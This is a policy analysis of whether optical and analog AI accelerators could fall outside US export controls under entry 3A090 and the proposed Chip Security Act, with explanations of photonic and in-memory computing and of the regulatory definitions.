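# Optical and analog AI chips as an escape from chip governance mandates

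## Chip mandates, optical and analog computing, and what an escape would require

Optical and analog AI chips do part of a neural network's arithmetic with light, or with electrical currents and charges that can take any value within a range. Ordinary digital chips do the same arithmetic by switching transistors between 0 and 1. Companies in the United States, Europe and China are developing optical and analog chips, mainly in the hope of using less energy per calculation.

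Governments restrict trade in AI chips by measured performance, and some lawmakers want the chips to have built-in features such as location verification. Nearly all the hardware these policies affect today is digital accelerators, chips that do neural-network arithmetic faster than general-purpose processors. If a developer could assemble enough optical or analog computing power to train or run the strongest models, and the rules did not cover that hardware, controls on digital chips would be much less effective.

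### Why governments regulate the chips

Developing a large AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute" in the policy literature. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for regulating AI through chips. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they occupy thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of power. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, regulators can count them and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them. The paper also estimates that data-center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule aimed at them leaves nearly all other computing alone.

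The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data.

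Optical and analog chips could make computing power harder to measure and the supply chain harder to control. If a chip adds numbers by letting light beams fall on a detector, a regulator has to decide what counts as an operation. An older factory might also be good enough to make such a chip. *Controlling Light*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays a claim by the president of Sintone, a Beijing firm, that China can make photonic chips at home because the process needs no extreme ultraviolet machines. CSIS adds that the status of Sintone's production line is unclear. Many chips described as photonic are optical interconnects, which carry data between processors as light and do no arithmetic, so being able to make them does not give a country a substitute for a GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common AI accelerator).

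### Performance thresholds and built-in mechanisms

A performance threshold is a number written into a rule. The main example for chips is the US export control under entry 3A090 of the control list kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It uses total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines how many operations a chip does per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Other thresholds apply to models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Switching to optical or analog chips would do little to avoid a training threshold like this, since a regulator can estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

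A built-in mechanism is a feature the chip must have, whatever its speed. *Chip security mechanism* is the general term for software, firmware, hardware or a physical feature that lets someone check a chip's location or detect its misuse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of small coprocessors embedded in larger chips to track location and security status. Some proposals go much further. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes export limits as static and calls for chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when needed.

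Most of the ambitious mechanisms are a long way from production. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and lists on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations, among those that still need research. One metering design scatters security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor every instruction and data transfer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for widespread deployment.

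These metering designs all depend on a digital chip whose instructions can be monitored, but light passing through a waveguide executes no instructions. A location check needs only some digital circuitry that can hold a key and answer a message.

### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the weights, and adds up the products. Take a layer with two inputs, 4 and 10, and two outputs. Its four weights form a 2×2 matrix, with 0.5 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.8 in the bottom row:

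- Output 1 = (0.5 × 4) + (0.2 × 10) = 4
- Output 2 = (0.1 × 4) + (0.8 × 10) = 8.4

Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total is one multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which engineers usually count as two operations. This layer needs four MACs. A layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs needs *n*² MACs, while most other work in the layer grows only in proportion to *n*. With 10,000 inputs and outputs, that means 100 million MACs and only tens of thousands of other steps. This explains the interest in any physical process that multiplies and adds efficiently.

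### Multiplying with light

An optical processor, also known as a photonic processor, can carry the two inputs as beams of brightness 4 and 10, in any convenient unit. Each detector receives its own copy of both beams. On the way to the first detector, the beam of brightness 4 crosses an element that lets half the light through, and the beam of brightness 10 crosses one that passes a fifth. The detector produces a current in proportion to all the light that lands on it: 2 + 2 = 4. The copies bound for the second detector cross elements set to 10 and 80 percent, and the reading there is 8.4. So the optical path multiplies and the detector adds, on all paths at once. (The beams need different wavelengths or some other separation. Otherwise they would interfere and their brightness would not simply add.)

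Weights are often negative, and brightness alone cannot represent negative values. Designers can subtract one detector's reading from another's, or they can work with phase, the position of a light wave in its cycle. An interferometer splits a beam into two arms, delays one arm and recombines them. The whole beam emerges if the crests coincide, and the waves cancel if one arm lags by half a cycle. For a phase delay φ, the fraction of light at the output is cos²(φ/2), so a delay of 90 degrees gives a weight of 0.5. A mesh of interferometers can apply a whole matrix, and it can handle negative weights directly because the amplitude of a wave can be negative.

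### Multiplying inside a memory array

Analog in-memory computing does the same job with electricity, in the array that stores the weights. Each weight is stored as a memory cell's conductance, which is how easily current flows through the cell. By Ohm's law, the current equals the voltage times the conductance.

Suppose the inputs are 0.4 and 1.0 volts and the conductances are 5, 2, 1 and 8 microsiemens, the same numbers as before on a different scale. The first two cells share an output wire and contribute 2 microamps each, so the wire carries 4 microamps. The other two cells contribute 0.4 and 8 microamps to a second wire, which carries 8.4. Currents that meet on a wire add together, so no separate circuit is needed to sum them. Some designs add charges on capacitors instead. Both approaches are attractive because the weights stay in place, whereas a digital chip spends much of its energy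 fetching them from memory.

### What stays digital

Neither method makes a complete computer. Between layers, a neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without this step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because multiplying by matrix A and then by matrix B gives the same answer as multiplying once by their product. Light beams in most materials pass through each other without effect, and a memory array that obeys Ohm's law can only scale and add numbers, so designers usually leave the nonlinear steps to digital circuits.

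Light is also hard to store, so a large model's weights and intermediate results sit in electronic memory, and a digital controller routes them. Attention, the operation that relates each word to the others in a language model, is a further complication. It multiplies two sets of freshly computed numbers, so there are no fixed weights to load in advance. Data moving between the digital and analog parts must also pass through a converter (a DAC on the way in, an ADC on the way out), which can use up much of the energy that the optics or the array saved.

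An optical accelerator for large models would still need memory and control chips, some of them from suppliers that regulators already watch. It would also contain digital circuitry that could include a security feature.

### Training and inference

Inference means running a trained model with its weights fixed. Training sets those weights by comparing the model's outputs with the desired ones, sending the errors backward through the layers and adjusting every weight slightly, then repeating the process many times. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which produces the outputs.

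It also requires finer control. Suppose output 1 in the example is too high by 0.1. The correction to the weight of 0.5 is the error times the input (0.1 × 4 = 0.4), multiplied by a small step size. With a step size of 0.001, the weight should fall by 0.0004. A memory cell with 256 distinct levels between 0 and 1 can only change in increments of about 0.004, ten times larger than the correction, so the correction is lost. Engineers can keep a precise digital copy of the weights and rewrite the array occasionally, but this requires more digital hardware and more writing to the array.

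Inference tolerates less precise arithmetic than training does, so it is the easier target for analog and optical companies. It is also a worthwhile one, since serving a popular model takes a great deal of compute. But customers whose supplier can only offer inference still depend on digital chips to train their models.

### How large the frontier is

According to NVIDIA, a Rubin GPU does 4 quadrillion (4 × 10¹⁵) operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers, and 35 quadrillion when training with 4-bit numbers. The more prominent figure of 50 quadrillion, for inference, assumes that the chip can skip many zeros (a "sparse" specification). Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

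NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs at 72 to a rack, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a report from a company event on December 1.

The natural yardstick for a cluster is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which the research group Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI data center by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its peak performance at about that of 1.11 million H100s. Its computers draw 946 megawatts, and the site cost an estimated $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share it, so a single training run may not use all of it.

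| Hardware | 8-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| One Rubin GPU | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | about 9 |
| One month of Rubin shipments | 1.3 × 10²¹ | about 640,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | about 1,110,000 |

On these numbers, a supplier would need about 1,250 processors as fast as a Rubin GPU to match 1 percent of Colossus 2. If its processors ran at a hundredth of that speed, it would need 125,000, plus the memory and networking to make them work together. The target is also rising. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than a threefold increase each year.

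Some proposed rules would apply far below this scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Under rules that strict, even a small stock of hardware they didn't cover would be a problem.

### Who has raised alternative hardware as a weakness

People who work on compute governance have known about the problem for some time, but they have paid little attention to optical chips. Sastry and colleagues covered them in a 2024 footnote, writing that optical computing "remains mostly speculative." They judged quantum computers distant and poorly suited to training, and thought that neuromorphic chips (brain-inspired designs, many of which compute with brief pulses) were useful mainly for inference and would probably still need the silicon supply chain. They also argued that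 more efficient hardware would not remove the need for large amounts of computing power. That is right, but a regulator also needs to know who sells the computing power and whether a rule covers it.

The same work makes the more troubling argument that denying a country advanced chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain free of US involvement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that built-in mechanisms would push adversaries further toward an alternative computing ecosystem. There is some evidence of such an effort, but less evidence that it is succeeding. Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, reports on a new photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai whose director says that fundamental scientific challenges keep the technology from reaching its theoretical performance.

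Others have criticized the thresholds themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, written when the US controls were new, warned that broad performance limits covered mainstream GPUs but left China able to buy some powerful specialized accelerators. The most direct criticism, in Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal's *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026), concerns neuromorphic hardware. These chips compute only when a signal arrives, so a count of floating-point operations is a poor measure of what they can do, and a policy based on that count may overlook powerful systems.

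The main example, IBM's NorthPole chip, gives the argument only limited support. NorthPole ran a language model with 3 billion parameters at lower latency and higher energy efficiency than GPUs. But the model was tiny by frontier standards, and the GPUs used 16-bit numbers for part of the work where NorthPole used 4-bit ones. The model was also a conventional neural network, so a regulator could count its multiplications.

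Koopmanschap and Barten consider chips that lack built-in security, and suggest that inspectors might verify them from outside, such as by measuring power and network traffic. They leave open whether this would work in every case. They also note that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If optical chips did the same work on a tenth of the power, a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s could be at that limit.

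A broader definition would close part of the gap. The draft treaty defines AI chips by their purpose and allows for hardware repurposed for AI. Either memory or speed can trigger its limit on clusters. An optical accelerator built for neural networks would fall under that wording regardless of how it performed multiplication.

### Four conditions for an escape

For optical or analog chips to offer a real way around chip mandates, four things have to be true together:

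1. The chip falls outside the definition, because the performance measure does not cover it or because the duty to include a mechanism does not apply.
2. It is useful at the frontier: it can carry a meaningful share of training or serving the strongest current models, with the necessary memory and software.
3. It is available in volume, which at today's scale means thousands of fast processors or far more slow ones.
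4. It stays uncovered long enough for someone to build a cluster and use it before regulators change the rule.

These conditions conflict. A company that wants to sell an accelerator for frontier models has to advertise its speed, which a regulator can compare with a threshold. Producing thousands of accelerators takes factories, customers and time, all of which give regulators warning. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year. Even if a regulator missed a review, the supplier would not easily succeed, because at the recent pace the largest data centers would have more than tripled in capacity in the meantime.

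## How the US export rule stopped naming optical and analog chips

To escape a mandate, a chip must first fall outside the legal definition. In US export law, the most important definition is entry 3A090. The October 2022 version expressly covered chips that compute with light or analog currents. A year later, BIS replaced it with a version covering chips that have "one or more digital processing units", and it has been unclear since then whether the entry covers optical and analog chips.

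### The 2022 text

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created 3A090, to limit China's access to computing for military and surveillance purposes, it set two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory. It also needed a processing score of 4800 or more, which it could reach in four ways:

- Conventional digital processors scored their speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.
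- Simpler digital circuits, which BIS called "primitive computational units", scored the same way.
- Analog, multi-value and multi-level units scored TOPS × 8.
- A chip with a mixture of these scored the sum.

A primitive computational unit could be almost anything with an input and an output, with or without adjustable weights. BIS's examples included analog multipliers and units that used photonics, nonlinear optics, analog memory, or memristors (components that keep the last resistance a circuit set). The list therefore covered multiplying both with light and inside a memory array.

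The fixed factor of 8 was a sensible shortcut because nobody had to measure an analog chip's accuracy. A chip that did 600 TOPS scored 4800 whether its arithmetic was accurate to four bits or to ten.

The rule counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit updated an output from N inputs, with every adjustable weight counting as an input. A MAC unit, which computes A × B + C, has three inputs, so on a literal reading it performed five operations, where engineers would count two.

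The 2022 text also had a gap. An analog chip that kept a model's weights in its arrays and sent only small results to other chips could have stayed below 600 gigabytes per second, which would have exempted it regardless of its processing score.

### The 2023 text and its formulas

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the data-transfer condition and replaced the four scores with one, total processing performance:

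**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip**

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of MACs per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 counts each MAC as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. If a chip supports several bit lengths, they must use the one that gives the highest TPP.

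The other measure is performance density:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a packaged chip can contain several. The applicable area includes only logic dies that come from a manufacturing process with non-planar transistors, the raised kinds used in advanced chips. The thresholds combine the two measures:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
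|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2400 to just under 4800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Below a TPP of 4800, the entry applies only to chips that their makers design or market for data centers.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 6.0 if its advanced logic measures 400 square millimeters, which puts it in paragraph a. At 500 square millimeters the density is 4.8, and the chip falls in paragraph b. At 1,600 square millimeters the density is 1.5, and the chip is outside the entry. The paragraph mattered because exporters could send paragraph b chips to China without a full license if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days.

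### Three chips on the TPP scale

NVIDIA's Rubin, a leading GPU, has a TPP of 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 at its 8-bit speed, which is 29 times the threshold. Its 4-bit training speed gives the same TPP, and its 16-bit speed gives a lower one.

In BIS's own example, a chip that does 600 TOPS at 8 bits has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4800, exactly at the threshold. If it handled only 4-bit numbers at the same speed, its TPP would be 2400. Under the 2022 text, which used a fixed factor of 8, an analog chip with 4-bit inputs and the same speed would have scored 4800. So even if the new formula does apply to analog chips, it is more lenient than the old one on the least precise of them.

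An analog array of 256 × 256 cells with 8-bit inputs performs 65,536 MACs per pass. At a billion passes per second (1 gigahertz), that is 65.5 MacTOPS, which gives a TPP of 2 × 65.5 × 8, or about 1,049. The array would have to run at about 4.6 gigahertz to reach a TPP of 4,800.

The 2022 text would have covered this array at half the speed. Each of its 256 outputs depends on 256 inputs and 256 weights, so N is 512 and each output counts as 1,023 operations. The whole array therefore counts as 261,888 operations per pass, about twice the usual figure, and reaches 600 TOPS at 2.3 gigahertz.

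Running one array at 4.6 gigahertz is difficult because every input needs a converter that can produce 4.6 billion values per second. But a chip's TPP is the total for all its arrays. Five arrays running at 1 gigahertz have a combined TPP of more than 5,200, so a designer can reach the threshold by adding arrays instead of running one faster.

### Why BIS rewrote the entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it changed the formula to simplify it. Companies had complained that the rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry had no standard definition. One commenter wanted a practical manual for programmable chips. Another pointed out that the reference to "bit-manipulation operations" could cover almost any data processing, including the work of a network router. BIS considered writing a guide with its technical advisory committee but decided simplifying the text would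 be better.

BIS also wanted to cover more chips. It had learned that some processors below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as those above them, and it described the new paragraphs as an expansion of the control.

BIS answered comments on 78 topics and then explained its changes to 3A090, but neither discussion mentions analog or photonic chips, or the analog paragraph BIS was deleting. BIS gave no reason to think that such chips had become harmless.

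BIS probably didn't intend to release optical and analog chips from the rule. The 2022 paragraph on conventional processors began with "one or more digital processor units", nearly the same words as in the new entry. BIS seems to have started from that paragraph and deleted the others, along with the complicated definition they relied on. The drafting did contain mistakes. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the data-transfer condition in 3A090, but the new 3A090 has no such condition. A reference to what a manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure" became "in annual or brochure".

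The wording was still in place in February 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the whole entry, including "digital processing units", the TPP formula and even "annual or brochure". By then the entry also covered high-bandwidth memory, under a new paragraph c, and included a presumption that certain chips from advanced factories are controlled.

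Two rules from 2026 did not change the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), from April, changed only dates in a note. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) changed how BIS reviews license applications for China. BIS used to presume denial, but now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as NVIDIA's H200. Among other conditions, an independent US laboratory must confirm the chip's performance, and shipments to China and Macau can be no more than half of those to US customers.

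The January rule makes the gap less useful. A company that already sold an analog chip with a TPP of 6,000 in the United States could apply for a license with some hope of getting one. But it would still need a laboratory to certify the chip's TPP, and the formula is of little help with analog hardware.

### Does an analog chip have a digital processing unit?

The entry covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units having either of the following", followed by the TPP thresholds. It is unclear whether the thresholds apply to the digital processing units or to the whole integrated circuit. If they apply to the units, analog arithmetic doesn't count toward TPP. If they apply to the circuit, all the arithmetic counts on any chip with at least one digital processor.

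Suppose a chip does 590 TOPS in analog arrays and 20 TOPS in digital circuits, all at 8 bits. If only the digital circuits count, its TPP is 160, far below any threshold. If the analog arrays count too, its TPP is 4,880 and the chip needs a license. Under the 2022 text, the figure would clearly have been 4,880, because exporters had to add the digital and analog scores.

The definition of TPP favors counting all processing units, digital or not, because it adds up performance over "all processing units on the integrated circuit" and does not include the word "digital". A company could reply that the phrase refers back to the digital units, and that BIS had a rule for mixed chips and deleted it.

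A more ambitious argument for coverage is that the analog array is itself a digital processing unit. Digital numbers enter and leave through converters, so from outside the whole block behaves like a digital multiplier. But a year earlier, BIS had used "digital" in contrast to "analog" in the same entry. Under that version, a photonic chip that multiplied digital numbers would have been an obvious case for the analog paragraph.

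The notes to the entry do not make clear whether it still covers analog chips. They list "in-memory processors" among the covered circuits, which sounds like analog in-memory computing, but some in-memory processors are fully digital. The same list appeared in 2022, when analog chips had their own paragraph, so BIS probably just carried it over.

There is also no official definition of "digital processing units." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* explains that the regulations put defined terms in quotation marks, and 3A090 uses this term without them.

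Counting all of a chip's computing power is the better reading. It fits the definition of TPP and BIS's aim of controlling chips that can train AI models, and it avoids the odd result of leaving a chip's main source of computing power out of a measure of computing power. It would also cover most real products, since a useful accelerator needs digital circuits for the nonlinear steps and for moving data. But a company could make a respectable argument for the narrower reading, and a chip with no digital processor would remain outside the rule.

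### Separate dies in one package

A designer might try to exploit this by putting the optics on one die and the digital circuits on another. This probably fails if both dies are in the same package, because 3A090 refers to entry 3A001 for examples of integrated circuits, and that entry lists multichip, hybrid, three-dimensional and optical ones.

Other parts of 3A090 also treat a package as one circuit. The density formula adds the areas of all the relevant logic dies. The 2025 text refers to the transistor count of "the final packaged IC" and describes memory and logic in a shared package as a "co-packaged" integrated circuit. A photonic die and a digital processor in the same package would therefore normally count as one integrated circuit with at least one digital processing unit.

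Putting the dies in separate packages on a circuit board is a more promising way to avoid the rule. The photonic chip would then be a separate integrated circuit with no digital processor. Entry 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards, would not control the board unless an individual chip on it met the limit in 3A090.a. BIS confirmed in 2023 that both entries depend on the performance of a single chip. However, all the data would have to travel between packages, which takes time and energy, and saving energy is the main attraction of optical computing.

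### The bit length of an analog signal

Even if analog arithmetic counts, someone has to decide what bit length to multiply by. A voltage or a beam of light has no bit length, and without the fixed factor of 8, several values could be used.

The simplest measure of bit length is the width of the digital number that enters the converter. For the 256 × 256 array, this gives 8 bits and a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 at 4.6 gigahertz. A manufacturer might argue that noise limits the real accuracy to 6 bits, which would reduce the TPP at the same speed to 3,600, below the main threshold.

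BIS has already dealt with a similar question for analog-to-digital converters, which it controls in 3A001. Exporters must measure a converter's resolution by the number of bits in its digital output, not by the "effective number of bits", which allows for noise. Applying the same approach to TPP would rule out the 6-bit argument. BIS has not written this approach into 3A090, but the converter rule would be the natural precedent.

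TPP is harder to calculate for chips that process numbers one bit at a time. Many analog designs feed an 8-bit input into the array in eight passes, to avoid needing a precise converter at the input. Suppose the array holds 8-bit weights and runs a billion passes per second. Because the weight is also an input to the multiplication, each pass could count as an 8-bit operation, for a TPP of about 1,049. But a complete 8-bit multiplication takes eight passes, so if only complete multiplications count, the TPP is 131. An eightfold difference is enough to move a large chip from well above the threshold to well below it.

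### Chips without advanced transistors

The density formula divides TPP by applicable die area, which is zero for a chip that contains only planar transistors. The result is undefined, which leaves another possible gap, unrelated to the word "digital".

It is more natural to conclude that such a chip has no performance density than to treat its density as infinite. Without a density, the chip cannot meet any threshold that requires one, so it would be outside 3A090 until its TPP reached 4800, where density no longer matters. Treating the density as infinite would put the chip over the 5.92 threshold in paragraph a.2, but it would perversely make chips from the oldest factories the densest of all.

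So the gap covers data-center chips with a TPP from 1600 to just under 4800. That range would be hard to reach with an ordinary digital chip made on an old process. An optical or analog chip might reach it more easily because its performance depends less on small transistors.

A single advanced component can bring an optical or analog chip back under the rule, however. A photonic accelerator might have a TPP of 2,000, counting all its processing units, and a digital control die of 50 square millimeters. If the control die has planar transistors, the accelerator is outside the entry. If it has non-planar ones, only those 50 square millimeters count as area, so the density is 40 and the accelerator falls under paragraph a. The control die would have to be larger than 625 square millimeters for the accelerator to fall below all the density thresholds at that TPP. A company that wanted to stay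 outside the entry would have to give up modern digital circuits entirely, even for the steps that light cannot do.

The size of frontier systems also limits how useful the gap is. It takes more than 29 chips with a TPP just under 4800 to equal one Rubin GPU, and more than 36,000 to match 1 percent of the Colossus 2 data center. That would be a large order for a new industry, but not for an established chip manufacturer.

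### Older entries for neural and optical hardware

Falling outside 3A090 does not put a chip outside export controls altogether. The control list contains several other entries that might apply, and some of them mention neural and optical hardware directly:

| Entry | What it covers | Performance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3A991.p | Integrated circuits not listed elsewhere | 8 TOPS, or 150 gigabytes per second of data transfer |
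| 3A001.a.6 | Optical integrated circuits for signal processing | None |
| 3A001.a.9 | Neural network integrated circuits | None |
| 3A001.a.14 | Chips that convert analog signals to digital and store or process the result | Depends on resolution; over 1.3 billion samples per second at 8 bits |
| 3A001.z | Anything in 3A001 that also meets 3A090's performance parameters | As in 3A090 |
| 4A004 | Neural computers and optical computers | None |
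| 4A004.z | Anything in 4A004 that also meets 4A090's performance parameters | As in 4A090 |

Entry 3A991.p applies most clearly, because it has no digital requirement and an accelerator that does 600 TOPS has 75 times the threshold performance. It is also the weakest entry, because BIS controls these chips only for anti-terrorism reasons, which in 2022 meant a license requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea. A company could sell such a chip to an ordinary commercial customer in China without a license.

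The entries under 3A001 and 4A004 are stronger, because BIS controls them for national security reasons and those controls extend to China. It is unclear whether the entries cover modern accelerators.

3A001.a.6 covers an optical circuit only if it contains a laser, a light detector and waveguides, the channels that carry light across a chip. It does not cover a photonic processor that takes its light from a separate laser. The circuit must also be for "signal processing", and a company could dispute whether multiplying a language model's weights counts.

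3A001.a.9 lists "neural network integrated circuits", with no definition or threshold. Taken literally, it would cover every AI accelerator. BIS cannot read it that way, because 3A991 is for devices that 3A001 does not control, and 3A991.p includes neural processors. Some neural processors must therefore fall outside 3A001.a.9. The phrase fits an analog array fairly well, because the array's cells physically store a network's weights and its wires add up the signals, whereas a GPU is a general-purpose calculator. This makes 3A001.a.9 a real risk for analog companies, even though its exact scope is unclear.

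Entry 3A001.a.14 could cover a fast analog chip because of its converters. The 256 × 256 array at 4.6 gigahertz would need 8-bit converters that take 4.6 billion samples per second, and the limit is 1.3 billion. But the limit applies to each converter unless several take turns sampling the same signal. Four such arrays running at 1.3 gigahertz would have a combined TPP of about 5,450 without any converter exceeding the limit. The entry does not cover converters with a resolution below 8 bits, whatever their speed.

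Under the more specific definitions in 4A004, an optical computer must use light to represent data, and its "computational logic elements" must consist of "directly coupled optical devices". A photonic accelerator represents data with light, and in a mesh of interferometers the light passes directly from one optical device to the next. But these devices multiply numbers, and electronics handle the steps between layers. The definition seems to describe a different kind of computer, in which optical switches replace transistors.

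A machine counts as a neural computer under 4A004 only if its hardware can adjust the weights and the number of connections "based on previous data". An inference chip that keeps the weights its owner loads does not obviously meet this condition, while a chip that updates its own weights during training comes much closer. The entry could therefore apply to the analog hardware that matters most for frontier development but not to simpler inference chips. It also covers components "specially designed" for such computers, so selling the chip on its own would not necessarily put it outside the entry.

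### Could 3A001.z close the gap?

BIS may be able to use the .z paragraphs to get around the word "digital" in 3A090. 3A001.z covers anything described in 3A001 that "meets or exceeds the performance parameters in 3A090". TPP and performance density are performance parameters, but having a digital processing unit is arguably a description of the chip. An analog accelerator with no digital processor could then fall under 3A001.z if it counted as a neural network integrated circuit and had a TPP of 4800.

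A note to 3A090 gives this reading some support. Under the note, the .z paragraphs apply to products that contain a chip meeting 3A090's control parameters, or that "otherwise" meet or exceed them. But BIS created these paragraphs for items that fell under two entries at once, so a company could argue that they were never meant to cover a chip that 3A090 itself leaves out.

4A004.z is less promising because it depends on 4A090, which requires a chip that meets the limit in 3A090.a. Still, BIS wrote in 2023 that 4A090 includes analog and hybrid computers as well as digital ones. That would be strange if BIS had meant the same rule to release analog chips from control.

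The .z paragraphs matter because they carry the same regional stability controls as 3A090, the legal basis for BIS's restrictions on advanced chips. BIS could adopt the broad reading by publishing guidance. A company that wanted certainty could request a classification before shipping.

### End uses and foreign factories

Low-precision hardware also has an advantage under BIS's restrictions on exports for particular purposes. One set of rules covers items for use in a supercomputer in China, which BIS defines as a system capable of 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second.) In a cluster of 8-bit analog accelerators, the conventional processors running alongside the accelerators would count toward these totals, but the accelerators would not, however much AI work they did.

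A chip's classification also affects how far US export controls apply to it abroad. Under foreign direct product rules, BIS can require licenses for goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. One of these rules, for advanced computing, covers items in 3A090 and the .z paragraphs. BIS told a commenter in 2023 that this rule covers some items that the older national security rule does not. An analog chip made in Europe or Taiwan could therefore be beyond BIS's control if it falls only under 3A991.p, unless the buyer or end use triggers another restriction. No wording of the entry would let BIS control a chip that a Chinese company designs and manufactures without US inputs.

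## The Chip Security Act and whether its mechanisms would reach these chips

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress meant to stop smugglers from moving advanced AI chips to China. It would require exporters to use a mechanism, such as a location check, to show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The bill defines the chips it covers mainly by reference to 3A090 and related export entries, so it is also unclear whether it covers optical and analog hardware. A version from June 2026 adds "functionally equivalent" products, which would remove much of that doubt if the final law keeps that wording.

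### Three versions of the bill

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the bill with six colleagues in May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists Senator Tom Cotton as lead sponsor of the Senate companion.

The original text of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered product before export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. License holders would have to report credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also study further mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions.

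The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer substitute for the original bill in March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The substitute's mechanisms must show whether a product has reached a "destination of concern", and on-site inspections are one option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds that the substitute doubled most of the original deadlines.

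Huizenga offered a third version in June 2026, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have Commerce first study which mechanisms are feasible and cost-effective, then require them only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee substitute, March 2026 | Defense-bill amendment, June 2026 |
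|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification | Reliable verification of illegal diversion | The same, within the limits of Commerce's recommendations |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, with a report to Congress at 210 days |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require it | The final rule must include it | The final rule may include it |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due in 1 year | Due in 2 years | Due in 2 years |
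| Adopting the results | Commerce must require mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, the first mechanisms would become mandatory around the end of 2027. Stronger ones might not follow until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years for the study and up to two more to act on it.

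### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House had passed its own defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators from both chambers were then working on a final package.

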